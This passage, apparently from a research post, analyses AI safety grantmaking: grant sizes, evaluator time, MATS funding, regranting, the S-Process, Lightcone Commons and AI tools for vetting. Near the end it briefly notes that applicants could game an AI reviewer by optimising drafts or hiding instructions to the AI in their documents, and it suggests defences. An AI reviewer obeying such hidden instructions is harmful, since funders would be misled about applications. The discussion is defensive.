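| Coefficient, capacity building | around $300,000 on average |
| Coefficient, technical AI safety, 2025 | less than $785,000 on average |
| Coefficient, AI governance call | usually $200,000 to $2 million a year at first |
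| UK Alignment Project, first 60 grantees | at most £450,000 on average |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | requests from $5,000 to $5 million |

The figure for technical AI safety is $157 million divided by the "more than 200" grants that Berger reported. A few very large grants can raise an average like this far above the typical grant.

The table is consistent with large funders avoiding small grants to save time, but doesn't prove that they do. Coefficient has far more money than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and would probably make larger grants even with plenty of evaluators. A better test is whether a funder's grants grow as its evaluators become busier.

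The LTFF's average grant did not grow steadily. It was about $38,000 in 2020 and $34,600 in the year to March 2023, although the number of applications had roughly quadrupled. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) reports a higher average in between, with $2.08 million going to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021, or about $61,000 each. The managers did plan to save time on smaller grants by writing a single sentence about most future grants and more about the larger ones.

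The LTFF is an awkward test case because it existed to make small grants and was often short of money as well as time. In 2023, Bergal announced that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar. A fund that short of money has to care about value per dollar, which favours small grants if they are as good as their supporters believe.

The LTFF's closure is better evidence that small grants had become a poor use of its managers' time. The fund never made its grants much larger, but its managers eventually left, partly for work they thought more valuable, as Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

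Pay can strengthen the preference for large grants. The standard 2% fee on Lightcone Commons pays evaluators $50 an hour for a $25,000 grant that takes 10 hours to evaluate, and $500 an hour for a $1 million grant that takes 40. Evaluators care about more than the fee, and funders can stop following anyone whose advice looks lazy. But a flat percentage gives evaluators little financial reason to spend a day on a student's request, even though *Lightcone Commons* tells donors that many of the most effective grants are small.

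### What small first grants can start

Ranking grants by this year's value per hour of grantmaker time leaves out the small projects that may later receive large grants. MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, was a student side project when Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 in 2019. According to Coefficient Giving, the first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

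The grants grew with the programme. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, made three grants totalling $195,000 for the first programme under the MATS name in late 2021, so the 2019 grant presumably paid for a forerunner. It gave just over $1 million for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. In May 2025, it gave $23,648,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*. A funder that made only multimillion-dollar grants could have made the 2025 grant, but in 2019 there was nothing that size to fund.

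In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger gives a similar example from housing policy. In 2015, a grant from his organisation let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who volunteered in his spare time, campaign full-time for more housing. Hanlon later founded California YIMBY, which helped pass a state law in 2025 that could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes.

The funder picked both examples after they had succeeded, and Berger's wife started work at MATS in December 2025. The alumni figures also don't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. A programme that turns away more than nine in ten applicants selects people who were already likely to do well. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

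Whether early grants are worthwhile for a funder depends on how many of them fail. Suppose a funder makes 20 early grants of $250,000, each taking 20 hours to vet, and one succeeds while the other 19 do no good. The grants cost $5 million, and vetting them costs another $3 million at $7,500 an hour. If the successful grantee later spends $11.8 million a year, as much as MATS receives from Coefficient, and does 1.3 times as much good per dollar as the funder's bar, the gain over funding work at the bar is worth about $3.5 million a year. The batch would then pay for itself in a little over two years. A batch of 100 grants with one success would take more than 11 years.

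These figures rest on the assumption that the successful project would not have started without the grant. The LTFF also funded MATS, which Asya Bergal counted among that fund's great grants, so Coefficient was not the only possible backer. But a funder can rely on others to make first grants only if they keep making them. Each large funder may do best by waiting until an organisation is big enough to be worth its evaluators' time. If all of them wait, fewer organisations will reach that size.

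This risk is greatest where one fund handles many of the small requests. In Zhang's 2023 question session, Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She said Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, so outsiders shouldn't assume that a project was poor because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. The LTFF's successor began with about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026.

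Donors who are new to the field may neglect small projects even more. Mowshowitz expects many people who become rich from AI companies to be very busy, to put a lot of their money into safe choices that are easy to understand, and to tend to miss small or unusual opportunities. He made this prediction while encouraging donors to join Lightcone Commons, where he is an evaluator, but the hourly ranking also implies the same for donors with a lot of money and little time.

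### Paying others to do the choosing

A large funder can support small projects by making one large grant to a fund or fellowship that chooses them. In Zhang's 2023 question session, Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy could not take on the LTFF's 250 or so grants a year without more staff, so the practical way for it to support those projects was to make a large grant to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy did something similar that year when it offered to add $2 to every $1 from other donors.

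In the earlier example, giving money to a small fund is by far the best use of a large funder's time. Suppose the large funder gives $2.7 million to a small fund, which makes 100 grants of $25,000 and spends $200,000 on wages and administration. If the grants do three times as much good per dollar as the bar, the total gain is $4.8 million. Even if the large funder spends 100 hours checking the small fund, it gains $48,000 an hour, more than six times the $7,500 an hour it could gain from a large grant. The small fund's grants would need to do only about 1.4 times as much good per dollar as the bar to match that $7,500 an hour.

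A calculation for the field as a whole must also count the 1,000 hours that the small fund's evaluators spend on those 100 grants. If they could otherwise have made large grants worth $7,500 an hour, the field would lose $7.5 million, more than the $4.8 million gained. If they would otherwise have done research worth $850 an hour, the field would lose $850,000. Large grants to small funds are therefore most useful when they pay for evaluators who would not otherwise have worked for a large funder.

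A fellowship can do the same for individual researchers. If MATS runs two cohorts of 100 a year, Coefficient's $23.6 million supports about 400 fellows, at $59,000 each. That is about 70% more than the LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023, but far less than first grants from Coefficient's governance call, which usually started at $200,000 a year. Choosing 400 people at the LTFF's rate of 12 hours per grant would take 4,800 hours, well over a year and a half of that fund's total staff time. Coefficient can instead study MATS in depth and let it choose the fellows.

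MATS has to supply those hours. At an acceptance rate of 4% to 7%, filling 100 places means turning away at least 1,300 people. According to *Where do MATS alumni go*, each research stream reviewed its own applicants until MATS began reviewing them centrally for the summer 2026 cohort. A cohort involves about 100 mentors, many of whom could also do valuable work elsewhere in the field. But the mentors learn about the fellows by working with them for weeks, and Habryka thought that even a few hours of shared work revealed more than an interview. A fellowship can therefore produce good evidence about people as a by-product of training them.

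The arrangement has gaps, because an intermediary funds only what its own rules allow. A researcher who wants $17,000 to finish a biosecurity project, or someone starting a new organisation, may not fit a 10-to-12-week fellowship with an assigned mentor. A large funder that relies on a few intermediaries also misses what they miss. Mowshowitz warns that donors may give too much to regranting organisations, which distribute other people's money. He says these organisations tend to be conservative and to make the same mistakes as one another. A funder could reduce that risk by supporting several intermediaries with different tastes, but vetting each one would take time.

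Fellowships also create new demand for small grants. Large grants had paid to find and train the MATS graduates who applied to the LTFF in the summer of 2023, and the graduates then needed small grants to continue their research.

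## Adding evaluators, sharing reviews and using AI

A fund that wants to keep making small grants without vetting less thoroughly needs more hours of skilled evaluation. It can hire evaluators, get part-time help from people with other jobs, reuse other people's reviews, or use AI for part of the work.

### Why evaluators are hard to hire

Coefficient Giving has little trouble attracting bright young applicants for grantmaking jobs, and fellowships such as Astra let them try the work first. One commenter thought the shortage was of people with six or more years of experience who could set a programme's direction, build a team and manage others. Without such people, a funder can't take on many beginners, because nobody has time to train them. The rest of the AI safety field also wants these experienced people, and the commenter guessed that those with established careers may be less open to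 an unusual kind of job.

Funders are also slow to trust new grantmakers with money. A research manager can read a new researcher's paper before it goes out, but a manager of grantmakers can't check a recommendation properly without repeating much of the investigation. The commenter thought this caution reasonable, but suspected that Coefficient had sometimes hired too slowly. Hiring too slowly there would affect the whole field, because Coefficient makes so many of the field's grants.

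When Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought was really good, or missed a reason why a grant would be bad, and she couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened. She was confident that lowering the hiring bar would lead to worse grants, but less sure whether this would outweigh the benefit of answering more people on time.

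The answer depends partly on how many applications the experts leave unread. Suppose a fund has 400 applications and enough money for 80 grants. An expert has time to review a random 200 of them and funds the 80 they rate highest. A less expert team reviews all 400 and funds the 80 it rates highest. If the expert's scores have a reliability of 0.34, the figure for one reviewer in the full pool of US medical research applications, the team needs a reliability of only about 0.16 to choose equally good grants. The team can be less accurate because it has twice as many applications to choose from. It would not have this advantage if the expert had time to read all 400.

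That comparison leaves out projects that could do serious harm, where one bad approval might outweigh many good ones. A reader of Bergal's essay suggested training junior evaluators mainly to recognise downside risk. They would rate the risk of each application, and a senior evaluator would check only the risky ones that the junior evaluators wanted to fund. If 20 of 100 proposed grants needed a three-hour check, the senior evaluator would spend 60 hours instead of the 300 needed to check them all. But this relies on junior evaluators noticing the danger, and Bergal complained that weaker evaluators missed such dangers.

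Funders could also recruit experienced grantmakers from other fields, who already know how to judge proposals, explain decisions and manage a set of grants but would still have to learn about AI safety. Hiring them seems more promising for judging applications than for active grantmaking, which requires knowing what the field is missing.

### Part-time experts or a full-time team

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund, and he favors part-time evaluators for that reason. A researcher notices that a method has stopped working when their own experiments fail, while a full-time grantmaker has to ask someone.

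But part-time evaluators spend a larger share of their hours on running the fund. Two hours a week of meetings and messages would take up 40% of a five-hour week, but only 5% of a 40-hour one. The LTFF asked its managers for at least five hours a week, and some worked less. They also have to divide their attention between the fund and their other work, which for Oliver Habryka now includes Lightcone Commons.

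EA Funds chose a full-time team for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It was impressed by the recent progress of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired a strong team. That progress was in strategy and fundraising, so it provides little evidence about how well full-time staff judge AI safety proposals. EA Funds still wants its new program officer to know the field well enough to have independent views. The new fund's first quarterly report should include early figures on its work, but it will take years to learn whether a full-time team chooses better projects.

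Under either arrangement, support staff can give evaluators more time for judgement. Habryka has valued his own time at about $700,000 a year to his organisation, or $350 an hour. Handing an hour of contracts and payments to an administrator who costs $85 an hour therefore saves about $265. When it launched the new fund, EA Funds was close to hiring a senior associate to run operations for all its funds. An administrator can also collect documents, arrange calls and send applicants standard questions. But the evaluator should usually call referees, because a vague answer about someone's research may need a technical follow-up.

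### Giving budgets to regrantors

A regrantor receives a budget and chooses which grants to make, usually alongside another job. Bergal thought it was easier to ask people to do this than to manage the LTFF, since regrantors can pick projects that excite them and work when they like, while a fund manager has to spend a certain number of hours on whatever applications arrive. Adam Gleave, for example, left the LTFF and later became a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal considered turning the LTFF itself into a regranting programme. She expected this to miss many good projects that came in through the application form, but thought it might still be better overall because managers would find it easier to keep doing the work.

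Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,400, well under half the LTFF's lifetime average. Regrantors can vet such small grants quickly when they already know the recipient, because they may have learned over years of working together what another evaluator would need hours to find out.

One Manifund regrantor, Joel Becker, paid for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Long founded Eleos AI a year later, which has since raised more than $2 million and run a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. In July 2023 two other regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a tool for exploring the internals of AI models, and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom. One of these regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch,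 later questioned whether the field was short of grantmakers. Manifund picked these examples to promote the programme, so they don't show how the typical regrant turned out.

Regrantors mostly fund people they come across, so they can miss good applicants outside their circles. Manifund tries to reach a wider range of applicants by choosing regrantors from different organisations, including competing AI companies, and mostly avoids people who already make grants or advise rich donors. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, so a separate budget let O'Gara make small, quick grants, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

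### The S-Process

The S-Process (the S stands for "simulation") lets a donor follow several evaluators without deciding in advance how much each project should get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that takes turns among the evaluators. Each evaluator has curves showing the value of each further dollar, and on each turn the algorithm uses them to give that evaluator's next dollars to the project where they would add the most value. Donors can simulate different ways of dividing their money among the evaluators and see which grants would result.

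*Lightcone Commons* applies the same idea to several donors. Donors rank evaluators much as evaluators rank projects. A donor might follow Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's first, then follow both. When two people want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets.

For example, one evaluator has $300,000 to allocate and another has $100,000. The first wants a project to receive $100,000, and the second wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first evaluator pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second evaluator also pays the remaining $50,000. If either budget changes, the software recalculates every grant without anyone rereading the applications.

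The second evaluator could pretend not to like the project, so that the first would pay the whole $100,000 and the second would have $75,000 more for other projects. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but says they can't do it without being obvious. He also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with shutting out those who try.

The SFF's process takes a lot of evaluators' time because they must familiarise themselves with every application in the round, even those outside their expertise. At least one evaluator then investigates each application. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, complained that the process made everyone return to every application repeatedly for short periods. He thought it was breaking down as the number of applications grew.

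Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to look at every application. They can stay within the subjects they know, and Mowshowitz plans to ignore applications outside his main interests by default. This saves time, but an application on an unusual subject may not reach an evaluator who understands it. Staff read every application as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. Evaluators with hundreds of applications to choose from will probably start with the highest-rated ones, which would give the staff considerable influence over where the money goes. One reader asked about this influence when the platform launched.

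### How Lightcone Commons divides the work

Habryka estimates that donors can decide in two or three hours, plus an introductory call, if they bring an evaluator they already trust. Donors who don't know the evaluators should allow about 10 hours to read their reviews and watch their debates, and those who want to choose projects themselves should allow about 50. The platform lets a busy donor judge a few evaluators instead of hundreds of applicants, though a donor with no knowledge of AI safety may find the evaluators hard to judge too.

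The donors expected in the first round included Jaan Tallinn, who offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million. The ARM Fund and the LTFF each planned to give about $2 million. By the launch, seven evaluators had agreed to take part, including Mowshowitz, Parikh, Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk.

At the minimum of 40 to 50 hours each, the seven would spend 280 to 350 hours getting started. If the round distributes $20 million, that is up to $71,000 per hour of their time. The LTFF gave out about $3,000 per hour of staff time in the year to March 2023. Even if the new evaluators spend five times the minimum, they will still give out at least $11,000 per hour. Their prior knowledge of the applicants may make up for some of the missing investigation, but vetting an unknown applicant will still take somebody a lot of time.

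The evaluators' 2% fee on $20 million would be $400,000, or about $57,000 each if the seven split it equally. The total will be lower because the largest donors pay lower rates and the platform waived both of its fees on the LTFF's money. Two of the evaluators, Habryka and Parikh, had managed the LTFF, so the waiver removed one conflict of interest. A reader pointed out that a more important conflict remained, because evaluators in such a small field will inevitably judge the projects of friends and former colleagues.

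Sharing reviews saves time when several funders are interested in the same applicant. If five funders each spent 10 hours investigating, they would use 50 hours. One 10-hour review, plus an hour for each funder to read it, would take 15. But five separate reviews would be more accurate. On the earlier figures for the full pool of medical research applications, five independent reviewers achieve 85% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while a single reviewer achieves 58%. Funders could keep some of that accuracy by sharing documents and interview notes but scoring the applicant separately.

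No donor or evaluator on the platform can veto a grant that another wants to make. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority, but it also lets one person's mistake fund a harmful project. If each of seven evaluators had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, there would be a 52% chance that at least one did. The platform encourages evaluators to share and debate their reviews, so someone who knows of a danger can warn the others, but this only helps if the person making the grant heeds the warning.

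Urgent projects can get money between rounds from direct grantors, who are regrantors with budgets on the platform. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators also recommend it in the next round, the first $10,000 of that recommendation refills the grantor's budget for other projects. If the evaluators keep rejecting a grantor's choices, the grantor gradually runs out of money. This rewards grantors for predicting which projects the evaluators will like, and those aren't always the best ones. The platform encourages donors to correct for this by partly refunding near misses and giving more to grantors whose projects turn out well.

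One reader worried that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka expected the average wait to fall to about two months after the first round, and hoped to switch to monthly rounds early in 2027 and make decisions in two to three weeks. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants, but it is too soon to know what the projects will achieve.

### Public reviews on grantmaking.ai

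Most information about AI safety projects stays in private messages, so each new donor has to collect it again. The software entrepreneur Matt Brooks leads grantmaking.ai, a website where a public database of organisations and individual researchers who need money is being built. Applicants can keep their own profiles up to date, including how long their funds will last. Experienced reviewers publicly name their favourite projects and explain their choices, and anyone can comment.

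To test the idea, grantmaking.ai planned a $1 million round with Manifund for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and promised to publish every application, review and decision. If the round went well, Brooks and his colleagues hoped to give out about $1 million a month. In August 2026 the project's Manifund account had about $240,000 in pending grants, including $19,650 for monitoring China's AI registry and $15,000 for putting mathematical safety research into the proof language Lean.

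Publishing reviews could also help with hiring. A funder who hesitates to trust a newcomer with money could read that person's past reviews and see which of their predictions came true. Newcomers would need to review projects before the results are known, and funders would need to look at the failures each newcomer recommended as well as the successes. grantmaking.ai hopes that good reviewers will receive regranting budgets, and is considering a training programme for them.

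Public reviews are poorly suited to gathering the information that most often reveals a bad applicant. A former supervisor who suspects someone of faking data is unlikely to say so on a website, and a reviewer may avoid criticising an organisation that could become an employer. In most of the adverse selection cases that Linchuan Zhang described, the funder depended on what people would say in confidence. Lightcone Commons allows for this by letting evaluators choose who can see each review and hiding all reviews from applicants. Public reviews are more useful for comments on a research plan, because others can correct technical mistakes and the next funder can reuse the assessment.

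### Judging ideas separately from people

A normal application requires one person to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and show that they can run it. An evaluator who sees only complete applications will reject people who would manage a project very well but have no original idea, as well as people who have an excellent idea but are busy or manage poorly.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, runs a programme called the Launch Sequence, in which people can propose a project without offering to run it. The institute develops the best ideas into plans, introduces the plans to donors and helps to find someone to lead each project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a shorter idea it uses. Atlas Computing, led by Evan Miyazono, instead wants to employ people full-time to look for neglected problems.

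Assessing plans separately from people can save evaluators some time. If a plan takes three hours to assess and a person takes five, an evaluator needs 80 hours to assess ten applicants with different plans, but 53 hours to assess one agreed plan and ten candidates to carry it out. The saving is only about a third because the evaluator still has to assess every person.

The $10,000 payment would also be 40% of the cost of a $25,000 project. Paying for ideas separately therefore makes more sense for large projects, or for plans that several people could carry out. Finding someone to lead the project may still be the hardest part.

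### What AI can do for evaluators

On Lightcone Commons, every evaluator gets AI tools and a generous allowance for running them, and decides how to use them. The SFF uses AI in five to ten parts of its process, according to a comment on *Lightcone Commons* by someone involved in running it. One tool compares evaluators' notes with a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes, and suggests improvements.

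Mowshowitz reported that AI tools had helped a lot in the SFF's 2026 round, and that improvements made during the round had brought large gains. He thought many more gains would be easy. But he still felt short of time, so the tools had not saved enough hours to make up for the growth in applications.

His account is a user's impression and doesn't compare the tools' judgements with evaluators' judgements or with what the projects later achieved, so it can't show how often the tools were wrong. A fund could test this by giving an AI model its old applications and comparing the model's choices with the evaluators' decisions, but high agreement might only mean that the model makes the same mistakes. To find out whether the model predicts success, the fund would have to use applications from after the model's training data ends, because the data might otherwise include the projects' results.

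The possible uses differ in how much they depend on information that is already in writing.

| Vetting step | What AI can take over | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First read | Summarise the application, sort it by subject and point out missing answers | Check a sample of the rejections for good projects |
| Track record | Find and summarise published work | Find out who did what in a joint project |
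| Research plan | Look for similar work, errors and unrealistic costs | Decide whether the work would matter if it succeeded |
| References | Suggest questions and organise the notes | Find people who will speak frankly, and judge their motives |
| Downside risk | List ways in which the project could do harm | Ask people with confidential knowledge, and decide what risk to accept |
| Administration | Draft agreements and check documents for gaps | Take legal responsibility and approve the payment |

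The steps that need a person limit the total saving. A 10-hour investigation might include four hours of reading, searching and writing, and six hours of conversations and decisions. If AI reduced the first part to one hour, the whole investigation would take seven hours, and the evaluator could handle 43% more applications. A 70% increase in applications, like the one the British Academy saw after introducing its lottery, would more than use up the saving.

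AI could itself cause such an increase by making applications quicker to write. An applicant can now have a language model adapt one proposal for ten funders. A well-written application is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the applicant has thought carefully about the plan. Chatbots also lead some people to apply. After its 2025 round, Astral Codex Ten said that a few applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", a term for delusions that develop in long conversations with a language model.

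Lightcone Commons gives each application a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A high score is little evidence about the quality of the project, because a good researcher who isn't fluent in English may have used AI to write the application. Dishonest applicants can also avoid a high score by writing the application themselves. An evaluator who doubts that applicants understand their own plans will learn more from a 15-minute call than from the score.

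Applicants with access to a model similar to the AI reviewer can also have it score many drafts and submit the best one. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the AI reviewer is as reliable as one human reviewer in the full medical research pool, and that half the variance of its errors comes from how the applicant words the proposal. Someone with an average project who tried ten independent wordings could then expect to rise from the middle of the ranking to about the 81st percentile without improving the project. Applicants could also hide instructions to the AI in their documents. A funder can reduce these risks by having the AI check specific facts instead of giving an overall score, and by asking some questions that applicants can't see beforehand.

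Evaluators who all rely on the same AI tools may also make the same mistakes. Based on the medical research figures, three independent reviewers achieve 78% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. If half the variance of each reviewer's error came from a shared AI summary, the three would achieve only 66%, less than two independent reviewers. Evaluators giving a second opinion should therefore read the application before the AI summary.

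AI helps least with an applicant who has published nothing and whom nobody at the fund knows. The evaluator most needs to learn how the person behaved in an earlier job or why another funder said no, and often nobody has written that down. A language model can find a former supervisor's address and draft the email, but the supervisor may speak frankly only to someone they trust. If AI saves an evaluator three hours of reading, one of the best uses of that time is to call a few former supervisors or other funders.
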